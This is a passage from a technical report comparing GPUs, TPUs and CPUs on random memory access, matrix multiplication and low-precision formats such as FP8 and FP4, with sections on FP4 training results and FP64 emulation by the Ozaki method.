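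A CPU wastes even more on a scattered read, because it fetches 64 bytes to get 4. Both chips benefit when programmers rearrange the data. *Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos* (Sun, 2026) describes a physics program that stores the same entry of successive matrices side by side. This layout gives coalesced reads on a GPU and suits a CPU's vector instructions.

When rearranging isn't possible, dividing bandwidth by the size of a request gives an upper limit on random reads per second:

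H100: 3.35 TB/s ÷ 32 bytes = 105 billion

CPU: 614 GB/s ÷ 64 bytes = 9.6 billion

The GPU's limit is 11 times higher because it has 5.5 times the bandwidth and its requests are half the size.

Neither GPUs nor CPUs are likely to get close to their peak memory bandwidth when reads are scattered. A DRAM chip has to open a whole row of memory cells before it can read any part of it, and a random read uses very little of each row. Walker (2024, *Enabling full-speed random access to the entire memory on the A100 GPU*) found that an A100 with a theoretical bandwidth of 1,900 GB/s reached about 1,600 GB/s when each random read covered 512 bytes, 1,400 GB/s at 256 bytes, and less at 128 bytes.

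### Measured speeds for random reads and writes

The traditional unit for measuring scattered memory access is GUPS, or billions of updates per second. *On the random access performance of Cell Broadband Engine* (2011) explains the standard test, RandomAccess, which updates randomly chosen 64-bit numbers in a table that takes up as much as half of main memory. Each process may look ahead at only 1,024 updates, to stop programs from sorting them into a convenient order.

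*Optimizing Bloom Filters on Modern GPUs* (Jünger, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) measures the limit of NVIDIA's B200 with a similar test and presents a program that comes within 8 percent of it. A Bloom filter is a compact table for checking whether an item is probably in a set. Each lookup checks a few bits at an effectively random place in the table. With a 1 GB filter, the B200 did up to 48.7 billion lookups per second, only about a fifth of the 250 billion that the simple formula allows (8 TB/s divided by 32 bytes).

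They also ran a CPU version on a 16-core AMD EPYC. The table compares the two chips on filters with 64-byte blocks, the size the CPU version used.

| Billions per second | B200 GPU | 16-core EPYC CPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups, 1 GB filter | 40.7 | 0.65 | 63 |
| Insertions, 1 GB filter | 20.8 | 0.45 | 46 |
| Lookups, 32 MB filter | 104.6 | 8.8 | 12 |
| Insertions, 32 MB filter | 72.4 | 1.2 | 60 |

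Three of the lead authors work at NVIDIA, and they chose a small CPU. A 192-core EPYC could do at most 12 times as many lookups, or 7.8 billion per second with the large filter, which would cut the GPU's lead from 63-fold to about fivefold. The 32 MB filter fits in either chip's cache, where the CPU does lookups almost 14 times as fast as in main memory, and the GPU only 2.6 times as fast.

Random access leaves a GPU's arithmetic circuits mostly idle. In tests of an older GPU filter, *cuSBF* (2026) found that lookups in a large filter used 61 percent of peak memory throughput but less than 9 percent of peak processor throughput.

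Hash tables, which use keys to store values at pseudo-random positions, need more work per lookup. *HierarchicalKV* (2026) reports about 3.4 billion lookups per second on an H100 with 94 GB of memory, with 32 numbers per value. The rate hardly changed as the table filled.

Scattered writes can also collide when several threads update the same location. Wahlgren and colleagues explain that the MI300A's GPU sends atomic additions to circuits in its shared cache, whereas a CPU core first takes exclusive ownership of the data and brings them into its own cache. This is fast if no other core is using the data. *On Optimizing Locality of Graph Transposition on Modern Architectures* (2025) tested five server and workstation CPUs and found that random atomic writes on the newer designs were about as fast as ordinary random writes.

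If many cores update the same number, ownership of the cache line that holds it has to keep moving between them. Moore and colleagues found that passing a cache line from one core to another takes at most 77 ns on Vera. On AMD's Turin, they found that it takes about 27 ns within a cluster of eight cores and 130 to 244 ns between clusters.

Collisions slow GPUs too. On hardware from around 2015, *Performance Analysis and Efficient Execution on Systems with multi-core CPUs* (2015) measured 38.6 billion atomic additions per second on a GPU when they were spread over an array and 0.7 billion when they all went to one variable. The CPU's rate fell from 2.2 billion to 0.13 billion. In Wahlgren and colleagues' newer tests on the MI300A, with arrays of up to a billion elements, the GPU was also faster at scattered additions, but its advantage disappeared when there was only one element to update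 or when very few GPU threads were running.

### Chains of reads and branching code

The GPU's thousands of other threads can't speed up a single chain of dependent reads. On the MI300A, each step of a chain through main memory takes the GPU about 1.4 times as long as the CPU. The difference is much greater for small amounts of data, because CPU caches are so fast. With 1 KB, a read takes 1 ns on the CPU and 57 ns on the GPU.

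*PoSME* (Condrey, 2026) describes a cryptographic task designed around this weakness. Each step reads eight memory locations in turn, choosing the next one using a hash, which is a scrambled summary of what it has read so far. A step took 5.9 microseconds on a CPU and 82.3 on an H100. Across four GPU models, the GPU was 14 to 19 times slower than the CPU in the same machine.

Memory latency can't be the main reason for the H100's times, although Condrey attributes them to it. Eight reads at 353 ns take less than 3 microseconds. Most of the other 79 microseconds must come from hashing and other work on a single GPU thread, which is slow at everything. The test also used only 64 MB of data, much of which could fit in a cache. The test is therefore better evidence about sequential programs in general than about memory.

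A GPU can outperform a CPU when a program has many separate chains. If a 128-core CPU follows one chain per core at 150 ns per step, an H100 can match its total speed with about 300 chains, and it can run far more. Interleaving several chains on each core makes the CPU faster, but its limit on random reads is lower than the H100's. Condrey's design limits this kind of parallelism by giving each chain its own 1 GB table, so an H100 with 80 GB of memory can hold at most 80 tables.

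CPUs also have prefetchers for some irregular patterns. One prefetcher in Vera records the addresses of reads that missed the cache and fetches the same sequence the next time it begins. In Moore and colleagues' pointer-chasing test, which repeats one random route, this gave Vera the shortest time per read of four CPUs for data up to 128 MB, but above 512 MB Vera's time was the longest. They expect the prefetcher to help programs that repeatedly read the same scattered positions, such as solvers for sparse equations. However, CG, which solves sparse equations, was the only one in a set of standard scientific kernels where Vera was not the fastest.

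GPUs also run branching code inefficiently, because a group of 32 threads has to run each path in turn. Loops that run longer in some threads than in others have the same effect. Suppose a program explores a network by giving each thread one node, and 31 of the nodes in a group have 10 neighbours while the other has 1,000. The group needs 1,000 rounds, and its threads do useful work 4 percent of the time.

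At worst, only one thread in each group does useful work. The H100 can advance about 530 groups per clock cycle, so it would complete about 530 useful instructions per cycle. AMD's Zen 5 cores can each sustain up to eight simple operations per cycle, or about 1,500 for 192 cores, and they run at higher clock speeds. A CPU would probably run such code faster, even if the code had unlimited parallelism.

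Programmers can often avoid this. *NeutronSparse* (Ai, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPU software for sparse matrices gives each thread one nonzero entry or a short run of them, instead of a whole row, so that no thread gets much more work than the others.

### When the data outgrow the GPU

Random access can slow down even within a GPU's own memory. Programs use virtual addresses, which the chip translates into physical locations, and it keeps recent translations in a small table. Walker found that random reads on an 80 GB A100 became much slower once they covered more than about 64 GB, because the tables couldn't cover more memory than that. He worked out which multiprocessors shared a table and restricted each group to less than 64 GB, which restored full speed across the whole memory.

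Data in the CPU's memory are a bigger problem. Many GPUs connect to the CPU through PCIe, the standard link for expansion cards. The version used by H100s carries about 64 GB/s in each direction, which allows at most 2 billion 32-byte reads per second, well below the 9.6 billion that the CPU's own connection to that memory allows.

Copying the data to the GPU first saves time only if the program does enough lookups. Copying a 1 GB table takes about 16 milliseconds. The 16-core CPU in Jünger and colleagues' tests could do 10 million lookups in that time, and a larger CPU perhaps 100 million. If a program needs fewer lookups than its CPU can do in those 16 milliseconds, copying the table takes longer than doing the lookups on the CPU.

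NVIDIA's combined CPU-GPU products have a faster link between the two processors. *BOOST* (2026) gives its bandwidth as 450 GB/s on the GH200, or 9 to 11 percent of the GH200's HBM bandwidth. *Understanding NVIDIA Grace-Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks* (2026) used a simple streaming program and measured less, 345 GB/s on the GH200 and 304 GB/s on the newer GB200. At 32 bytes per read, 304 GB/s would allow 9.5 billion reads per second, almost exactly the CPU's limit. So with the best available link, a GPU can read data in CPU memory roughly as fast as the CPU can. Operators with enough money can instead spread the data over the HBM of many GPUs.

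### Where AI models use irregular access

Language models read from irregular places in memory, but they usually read a long block at each one. The first step in Falcon-7B, for example, is to look up each token's row of 4,544 numbers in an embedding table. The row's position depends on the token, so this is a gather, but each row is 9 KB long and fills 284 consecutive sectors. The lookup also reads very little data compared with the 165 MB in just one of the model's larger weight matrices.

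The same is true of mixture-of-experts models. Nobody knows in advance which experts a token will go to, but each expert in DeepSeek V3 has about 44 million weights, which the chip can read as a few continuous blocks. The irregular part is sorting the tokens. The software gathers those that go to the same expert, multiplies them by its weights in one batch, and sends the results back to their original places. Experts also get unequal numbers of tokens, which can leave some GPUs waiting for others.

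Stored keys and values are scattered too. Serving software often splits them into pages, small blocks that can go anywhere in memory, because the length of each answer isn't known in advance. Llama-3.1-8B stores 4,096 bytes per token in each layer, so a page of 16 tokens holds 64 KB per layer. Since Walker's A100 reached 84 percent of its theoretical bandwidth with random reads of only 512 bytes, scattering blocks this large should reduce speed very little.

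Text generation is also a dependent chain, from token to token and from layer to layer. The essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that a matrix multiplication on an A100 takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and around 100 microseconds to use the chip well. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications in a row would take about 20 milliseconds per token. This limits how fast a model can answer one user, but unlike in pointer chasing, each step includes millions of reads whose addresses are known in advance.

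Recommendation systems come closer to truly random access. They keep a list of numbers, often a short one, for every user and product. The *HierarchicalKV* tests used lists of 32 numbers, or 128 bytes each. GPUs look these up very fast, but a billion of them take up 128 GB, not counting the keys used to find them, and the test GPU had only 94 GB. HierarchicalKV can therefore keep some of the lists in the CPU's memory.

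Graph neural networks combine information from connected items, such as atoms in a molecule or people in a social network. To do this, they multiply by sparse matrices, in which most entries are zero. Some versions of attention also use sparse matrices. Neither GPUs nor CPUs multiply by them efficiently. *Occamy* (Paulin, Scheffler and colleagues, 2024) collected the best published results for multiplying sparse by dense matrices in FP64. An A100 GPU reached 2.9 percent of its peak and an AMD Rome CPU 8.1 percent. The A100 would still be about three times as fast because its peak is much higher, although the figures come from separate studies. Paulin and colleagues' experimental chip, which has circuits for following lists of positions, reached 42 percent of its peak.

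Accelerators with larger matrix units can do worse than GPUs here. Ai and colleagues found that Huawei's Ascend 910B, running its official software, was 1.2 to 4.1 times slower than an A100 at sparse multiplication, though the two chips have similar peak speeds and bandwidth. The Ascend's matrix unit works on blocks of at least 16 × 16 numbers. In five real datasets, zeros made up an average of 33 percent of the entries in the blocks it had to process, compared with 4 percent for the 4 × 4 blocks a GPU can use. Ai and colleagues made up for this with better software, which ran 1.03 to 3.07 times as fast on the Ascend as leading GPU libraries did on the A100.

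Irregular sparsity could matter more in future. A commenter on the clock-speed essay points out that most possible connections in the brain don't exist, and argues that GPUs gain little from skipping connections in such an irregular pattern. If AI models became sparse in this way, a GPU's matrix arithmetic would be less useful, and its lead over CPUs might shrink. For now, irregular sparsity matters mostly for brain simulations, such as the one on LineShine, rather than for the models that AI companies train.

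The claim about arbitrary memory operations is therefore correct for large numbers of independent reads and writes in the GPU's own memory, but it explains little of why language models run on GPUs. Those models mostly read long blocks of memory in a predictable order, which a CPU with fast memory can also do.

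## Matrix multiplication at 16, 8 and 4 bits

During training, during prefill and with large batches, a language model's speed depends mainly on how fast the chip can multiply matrices. GPUs and TPUs have their largest lead over CPUs in this work, because they devote far more of the chip to matrix arithmetic and the newest ones can use 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers.

### How a chip multiplies large matrices

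Multiplying two matrices of 8,192 × 8,192 numbers takes 2 × 8,192³ operations, or 1.1 trillion FLOP, and gives 67 million results. Each result combines one row of the first matrix with one column of the second. If an H100 GPU read the row and column from main memory for each result, with the numbers stored in BF16, it would read 2.2 TB, which would take about 660 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond at the GPU's peak speed. The software therefore has to use each number many times each time it reads it from main memory.

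It does this by cutting the result into tiles, for example of 128 × 128 entries. Each of the GPU's multiprocessors computes one tile at a time:

1. The multiprocessor sets up 16,384 running totals in its registers, one for each entry in the tile. In FP32 they take up 64 KB.
2. It copies 128 rows of the first matrix and 128 columns of the second into its on-chip memory, but only the first 64 numbers of each. These two slices take up 16 KB each.
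3. It multiplies the slices and adds the products to the running totals. Every number in the slices takes part in 128 multiplications.
4. It does the same with the next 64 numbers of each row and column, which it started to fetch during step 3.
5. After 128 rounds the totals are complete, and it writes them to main memory.

Tiling cuts the reading to 17 GB, which still takes 5 milliseconds. The cache that all the multiprocessors share reduces it further. Tiles side by side in the result need the same rows of the first matrix, and tiles above one another need the same columns of the second. If 128 multiprocessors work on a block of 8 × 16 tiles at once, main memory supplies each row and column only once per block. This cuts the reading to 1.6 GB, which takes half a millisecond, so the arithmetic now takes longer than the reading.

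CPU software uses tiles in the same way, with the CPU's caches and registers. The best tile sizes depend on the chip and the shapes of the matrices. Bayraktar (2025), who manages NVIDIA's math libraries, estimates in *Beyond double precision* that there are more than a million possible programs for a matrix product on a recent NVIDIA GPU. One of the libraries uses a small AI model to pick a program for each matrix product.

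Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2026) say in *FalconGEMM* that chip makers' libraries already run close to the hardware's peak, so their own software uses methods that need fewer multiplications. Strassen's algorithm, the best known of these, multiplies matrices of 2 × 2 blocks with seven block multiplications instead of eight, but needs more additions and memory traffic. Their software ran 8 to 18 percent faster than standard libraries. It helped on both GPUs and CPUs, so it doesn't change the gap between them much.

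### Tensor cores and systolic arrays

Matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, do the multiplication in step 3. Moreira compares them with simpler circuits. A scalar unit multiplies one pair of numbers per instruction. A vector unit takes n numbers from each of two lists and multiplies them pair by pair, which gives n products. A matrix unit takes the same two lists but multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, which gives n² products. It adds these to a grid of n² running totals that it stores internally. Repeating this for each column of the first matrix and the matching row of the second gives the full matrix product.

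This reduces data movement as well as the number of instructions. In Moreira's example, a vector unit with 16 lanes and a 4 × 4 matrix unit each do 16 multiply-adds at a time. The vector unit moves 2,048 bits to and from the registers, while the matrix unit moves only 256.

According to Bayraktar's figures for an old manufacturing process, fetching the instruction and inputs for a single 16-bit multiply-add takes 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. A tensor-core instruction does many multiply-adds, so fetching it and its inputs takes only 22 percent as much energy as the arithmetic. On an H100, one such instruction can multiply a 64 × 16 block by a 16 × 256 block, which takes 262,144 multiply-adds.

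Google's TPUs use a systolic array, a large grid of simple multiply-add cells. In the usual design, each cell holds one weight, and the inputs enter at one edge and move one cell per clock cycle. A cell multiplies the input by its weight, adds the product to the sum arriving from the cell above, and passes the new sum down and the input sideways. Finished sums come out at the bottom. According to SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7 Ironwood*, the array in the Ironwood TPU measures 256 × 256 cells. Each input is therefore used in 256 multiplications without another read from registers or memory.

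A 256 × 256 array can do 65,536 multiply-adds per clock cycle. The H100 has 528 tensor cores that each do about 500 per cycle. Large arrays need less control circuitry per operation, but they are harder to fill. When a matrix is smaller than the unit, the software pads it with zeros, and Moreira calculates that a 9 × 9 product on a 16 × 16 unit uses only 18 percent of the operations. The attention step in Falcon-7B includes products that sum only 64 terms per result, which would fill at most a quarter of a 256 × 256 array.

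### Why shorter numbers are faster

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a fraction that sets its exact value. The fraction and an implied leading 1 together form the significand.

| Format | Sign + exponent + fraction bits | Significand width | Width squared | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1 + 11 + 52 | 53 | 2,809 | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| FP32 | 1 + 8 + 23 | 24 | 576 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
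| BF16 | 1 + 8 + 7 | 8 | 64 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8, version E4M3 | 1 + 4 + 3 | 4 | 16 | 448 |
| FP8, version E5M2 | 1 + 5 + 2 | 3 | 9 | 57,344 |
| FP4 | 1 + 2 + 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A chip multiplies two floating-point numbers by adding their exponents and multiplying their significands. As in long multiplication, every digit of one significand is multiplied by every digit of the other, so the area and energy use of a multiplier grow roughly with the square of the significand's width. An FP64 multiplier combines about 2,800 one-bit products, compared with 64 for a BF16 multiplier.

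By this rule, FP8 multipliers should take up about a quarter of the space of BF16 ones. The H100 is only twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, partly because the circuits that hold the running totals and much of the wiring don't shrink as much as the multipliers. Among newer chips, NVIDIA's Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, and AMD's MI455X is 4 times as fast.

Shorter numbers also take less time to move, which raises the maximum speed of text generation. A cache can hold four times as many numbers in FP4 as in BF16.

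### Shared scaling factors

Ignoring sign, FP4 has only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To represent the much wider range of numbers in a neural network, the software divides each small block of numbers by a shared scaling factor before rounding, and the chip multiplies by that factor later.

NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes two 4-bit formats in which each block of numbers shares a scale factor. MXFP4, an industry standard, has one 8-bit factor for every 32 numbers, and the factor has to be a power of two. NVFP4, NVIDIA's own format, has one for every 16 numbers and stores it in FP8, which allows finer steps. It also has an FP32 factor for the whole matrix. Including the block factors, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

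Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.9 and another is 0.05. Both are divided by the block's scale factor, which must be at least 0.15 to keep 0.9 within FP4's maximum of 6. MXFP4 has to round this factor up to 0.25. Then 0.9 becomes 3.6, rounds to 4 and comes back as 1.0, while 0.05 becomes 0.2 and rounds to 0. NVFP4 can use a factor of 0.156 (leaving aside the one for the whole matrix), so 0.9 comes back as 0.94 and 0.05 as 0.08, which is still crude but closer than 0.

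Tensor cores in NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200 and B300, apply the scale factors in hardware. They multiply pairs of short numbers from two input blocks, add up the products, multiply the sum by both blocks' factors, and add the result to a more precise running total. According to Bayraktar, the H100's generation could only scale whole matrices in hardware. DeepSeek and others wrote software to scale smaller blocks, which improved accuracy but lost some speed.

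### How fast current chips are

At the H100's peak of 989 TFLOP/s in BF16, the 8,192 × 8,192 product takes 1.1 milliseconds. *LIA* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured 40 TFLOP/s on Intel's Granite Rapids CPU, and at that rate the product would take about 27 milliseconds. This 25-fold difference overstates the GPU's advantage because it compares the H100's theoretical peak with a measured CPU speed. The earlier estimate of about 20-fold was more realistic. A Granite Rapids CPU with more cores or better software might do better than the one tested.

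The table gives speeds in TFLOP/s without sparsity, which the next paragraphs explain. The GPU figures are peak speeds from NVIDIA and AMD. The figures for Ironwood come from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, and those for Google's newer TPUs come from Tom's Hardware. The CPU figures are measurements by Kim and colleagues and by Moreira. A dash means that the chip lacks the format or that these sources give no speed for it.

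| Chip | FP64 | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 GPU | 67 | 989 | 1,979 | – |
| NVIDIA B200 GPU | 37 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| NVIDIA B300 GPU | 1.25 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 |
| NVIDIA Rubin GPU | 33 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 |
| AMD MI455X GPU | 5 | 5,000 | 20,100 | 40,300 |
| Google Ironwood TPU | – | 2,307 | 4,614 | – |
| Google TPU 8t (for training) | – | – | – | 12,600 |
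| Google TPU 8i (for inference) | – | – | – | 10,100 |
| Intel Granite Rapids CPU, measured | – | 40 | – | – |
| Intel Sapphire Rapids CPU, measured | – | 20 | – | – |
| IBM POWER10 CPU, measured | about 3 | – | – | – |

Rubin's BF16 peak is 100 times the speed measured on Granite Rapids, and its FP4 peak is 875 times that speed. Granite Rapids can multiply matrices of 8-bit integers (INT8), but it has no circuits for FP8 or FP4, so it falls further behind as models move to shorter floating-point formats.

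Many advertised speeds are higher than those in the table because they assume structured sparsity. If two of every four weights are zero, the hardware can skip them, which usually doubles the peak speed. Developers have to remove weights to create this pattern, and few large language models have it. NVIDIA's specifications for the B200 and B300 give FP8 and BF16 speeds with sparsity, and FP4 speeds with and without it. For Rubin, NVIDIA lists 50,000 TFLOP/s in FP4 for inference, which assumes sparsity, and 35,000 for training, which doesn't.

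These figures are easy to mix up. A table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* makes the B300 look more than twice as fast as the B200 in FP8, because it lists the B200's speed without sparsity and the B300's with it. NVIDIA gives both GPUs the same FP8 speed. One of NVIDIA's own charts projects ten times as many tokens per megawatt for Rubin as for the B200, but it uses sparse FP4 for Rubin and dense FP4 for the B200. Formats also get confused. Matsuoka (2026) explains in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* that earlier versions of the paper gave Rubin less than a quarter of its real FP8 speed, because a third-party table had listed the BF16 figure as FP8.

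Much of the recent gain in energy efficiency comes from shorter number formats. At 700 watts, an H100's peak is 1.4 TFLOP/s per watt in BF16. NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts for a Rubin GPU in some of its comparisons, which gives 2.2 TFLOP/s per watt in BF16, 9.7 in FP8 and 19 in FP4. In BF16, Rubin is only about 1.6 times as efficient as the H100. Granite Rapids CPUs draw up to 500 watts, and smaller models draw less. A CPU delivering 40 TFLOP/s at 350 watts would reach 0.11 TFLOP/s per watt, a twelfth of the H100's peak.

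SemiAnalysis compares the cost of running models in FP8 on different chips, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and a speed of 100 tokens per second for each user. A million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on a B200 and $0.276 on a B300. The B300 costs the most, probably because its extra speed is in FP4, which this comparison doesn't use. Google says in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that the TPU 8i delivers 80 percent more performance per dollar than its predecessor.

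### What FP8 and FP4 cost in training

These speeds are useful for training only if the resulting models are about as good as those trained at higher precision. Developers have largely settled this question for FP8. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) describes DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, as the first successful use of block-scaled FP8 training at that size. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that FP8 saves about 16 GB of memory per GPU when training that model, because the intermediate results needed for the backward pass take up less space.

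FP4 is newer. In 2025, NVIDIA tested its NVFP4 training method by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens twice, once in FP8 and once mostly in FP4. The FP4 model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed within 1 percent of the FP8 model's for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5 percent higher. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the FP4 model scored 62.58 percent and the FP8 model 62.62. The FP4 model scored higher on one set of school math problems (92.3 against 89.1) and lower on coding (56.7 against 59.5). NVIDIA suspects the coding gap is partly noise.

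NVIDIA used FP4 only for the matrix products in ordinary layers, which each have one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. It kept about 16 percent of these layers in BF16, mainly at the end of the network, because training failed when every layer used FP4. The attention products, the embeddings, the output layer and the steps between layers also stayed in BF16 or FP32. The master copy of the weights stayed in FP32 because each training step changes a weight by a tiny amount that a short format would round away.

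The FP4 layers need further tricks:

- The software mixes neighbouring numbers before rounding, using what mathematicians call a Hadamard transform. This spreads one very large value over its neighbours, so that it doesn't set the scaling factor for the whole block.
- It scales the weights in square blocks, so that they round to the same values in the forward and backward passes.
- It rounds the gradients, which show how the error changes with each number, at random. For example, 2.25 becomes 2 three times out of four and 3 otherwise, so the errors average out.

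NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) used this recipe at a much larger scale, with 550 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. Training a second model entirely in BF16 for comparison would have been very expensive, so the developers copied the model at three points in training and continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. The FP4 run's loss averaged less than 0.4 percent higher than the copies' loss. The gap might be larger against a model trained entirely in BF16, because the copies had done nearly all their training in FP4. When training became unstable late in the run, switching to BF16 didn't help, which suggests that FP4 wasn't the cause.

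Results with full comparison runs are somewhat worse. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training*, combined the best parts of several recipes and trained on a trillion tokens. The final loss was almost 1.2 percent higher than with BF16 for an 8-billion-parameter model and about 0.8 percent higher for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), which covers models of up to 7 billion parameters, the gap is 0.94 percent with NVIDIA's recipe and 0.59 percent with an improved one.

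Agrusa and colleagues also found that short tests can mislead. Their 8-billion-parameter model, with every layer in FP4, seemed to train well for more than 300 billion tokens before training failed. The ranking of different recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens. This is a reason for caution about *Full-Stack FP4* (2026), which tested individual design choices on a one-billion-parameter model with only 20 billion tokens. Its method uses FP4 in every block of the model, including parts of attention, but still leaves the most sensitive attention products in BF16.

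As FP4 gets faster, the layers that stay in BF16 take up a growing share of the time. Suppose that 85 percent of the arithmetic runs in FP4 and the rest in BF16. On a B200, where FP4 is four times as fast as BF16, the job runs 2.8 times as fast as it would in BF16 alone. On Rubin, FP4 is almost nine times as fast as BF16, but the job runs only 4 times as fast, slightly less than the 4.4 times it would reach entirely in FP8. If the remaining layers used FP8, as NVIDIA suggests they could, the job would run 7.6 times as fast.

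Running a trained model in FP4 is easier than training one in FP4. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares the released FP4 version of a model with its BF16 version. Both solve 52.2 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a software engineering test. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the FP4 version scores 22.1 percent and the BF16 version scores 24.4 percent. The FP4 version does better on some other tests.

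Some developers now release models in short formats from the start. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stores its experts in FP4 and most of its other weights in FP8. Chips without FP4 circuits can still run it, as *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) shows with an older AMD GPU, but they have to unpack the weights into a longer format first. On such GPUs, and on CPUs, FP4 therefore saves memory and bandwidth but doesn't make the arithmetic faster.

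### Rebuilding FP64 from short numbers

Many scientific simulations still need FP64, but AI chips are losing the circuits for it. NVIDIA's FP64 peak fell from 67 TFLOP/s on the H100 to 1.25 on the B300. The B300's peak is less than half of what Moreira reports for one POWER10 CPU on a standard FP64 benchmark. AMD's FP64 peak fell from 78.6 TFLOP/s on the MI355X, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces MI350X and MI355X AI GPUs*, to 5 on its successor, the MI455X.

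This can slow down even simple simulations that memory bandwidth normally limits. Matsuoka, who directs Japan's RIKEN supercomputing center, gives the example of a program that updates each point of a grid from its neighbours, doing about half a FLOP per byte of data moved. The B300's memory could supply enough data for 4 TFLOP/s, three times what its FP64 circuits can do.

Some programs can do most of their work in fewer bits and then correct the result. To solve a large set of equations, a GPU can find an approximate solution in FP16, calculate the remaining error in FP64, use it to correct the solution, and repeat until the error is small enough. Bayraktar reports that this made one solver 3.9 times as fast on an NVIDIA GH200 and let it do 5.7 times as much work per watt. The HPL-MxP benchmark for supercomputers uses the same idea. Between 2015 and 2024, 31 of the 52 finalists for the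 Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, used reduced or mixed precision.

The Ozaki method instead rebuilds FP64 matrix products from low-precision ones, so scientists don't have to change their algorithms. The original version splits each number into several short pieces, as you could split 123,456 into 123,000 and 456. The tensor cores multiply the pieces exactly, and the software adds up the results in higher precision. With seven pieces per number, there are 49 pairs to multiply, but 21 of the products are small enough to leave out.

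A newer version, Ozaki II, uses remainders. To multiply 23 by 37, one can work with the remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13:

- Divided by 7, the two numbers leave 2 and 2, whose product is 4.
- Divided by 11, they leave 1 and 4, whose product is 4.
- Divided by 13, they leave 10 and 11, whose product is 110, which itself leaves 6.

The only number from 0 to 1,000 that leaves remainders of 4, 4 and 6 when divided by 7, 11 and 13 is 851, which is the right answer. For matrices, the software scales the FP64 numbers into whole numbers. It then calculates their remainders for a set of small divisors, multiplies the matrices of remainders on the tensor cores and reconstructs the full result.

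Matsuoka calculates that Ozaki II takes 3r + 1 matrix products in FP8 for r divisors. His estimates imply 12 divisors, so each FP64 product takes 37 FP8 products. Rubin is about 530 times as fast in FP8 as in native FP64, so it could reach at most 473 TFLOP/s with this method, 14 times its native FP64 speed.

Measurements support part of this case. Bayraktar reports that a B200 solved dense systems of equations at 68.4 TFLOP/s with the original Ozaki method and 34.5 TFLOP/s with its FP64 circuits, and that the Ozaki method did 1.7 times as much work per watt. NVIDIA lists 200 TFLOP/s for Rubin on matrix products with this kind of emulation.

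Matsuoka argues that FP8 could handle most matrix work in science, but only if the chip converts numbers into remainders and back fast enough and keeps the intermediate results on the chip instead of sending them through main memory. Rows with numbers of very different sizes may still need native FP64. He expects large dense products on Rubin to reach only about half the ceiling because of the conversion work. With current software, the native FP64 circuits are still better for sparse matrices and for multiplying a matrix by a single vector. Three-dimensional Fourier transforms, which many simulations use, would take 5 to 7 times as long with FP8 on a B300 as its memory bandwidth requires, but still less time than with its native FP64. Most of these figures come from his performance model, and he plans to publish measurements later.

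Part of the problem is that NVIDIA has also cut INT8 speed. The B200 can do 4,500 trillion INT8 operations per second, but Rubin can do only 250 trillion. INT8 suits Ozaki II better than FP8 does because it needs only one matrix product per divisor. One of Matsuoka's proposals is to bring back fast INT8.

AMD is instead making a separate GPU for science, the MI430X, which it expects in 2027. AMD expects it to reach 288 TFLOP/s in native FP64 and 9,200 TFLOP/s in FP4, less than a quarter of the MI455X's FP4 speed. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States plans to use the MI430X in its next supercomputer, Discovery, and two European machines will also use it.

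## CPUs with matrix units and stacked memory

HBM and matrix units give GPUs most of their lead on neural networks, but a CPU can have them too. The LX2, the processor in LineShine, has both. It uses about as much power as an H100 GPU and has slightly more memory bandwidth and nearly the same FP64 speed. But it has only a quarter of the H100's BF16 speed and less than half its HBM capacity.

### Earlier designs

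Fujitsu's A64FX, the CPU in Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, has HBM but no matrix unit. Its 32 GB of HBM delivers about 1 TB/s, slightly more than the V100, NVIDIA's best GPU when Fujitsu presented the chip in 2018. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) lists the A64FX's 48 cores at 3.4 TFLOP/s in FP64. Its vector units can process four times as many 16-bit numbers as 64-bit numbers at once, giving about 13.5 TFLOP/s, compared with 125 for the V100's tensor cores. HBM therefore brought the A64FX level with the V100 in bandwidth, but without a matrix unit it was about nine times slower at the matrix products that dominate training.

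Intel added a matrix unit called AMX to its server CPUs in 2023, starting with Sapphire Rapids. One AMX instruction multiplies a 16 × 32 block of BF16 numbers by a 32 × 16 block, which takes 8,192 multiply-adds over 16 clock cycles, or 1,024 FLOP per cycle for each core. AMX also supports INT8 and, in newer chips, FP16. It doesn't support FP32 or FP64, so it is of little use for most scientific simulations.

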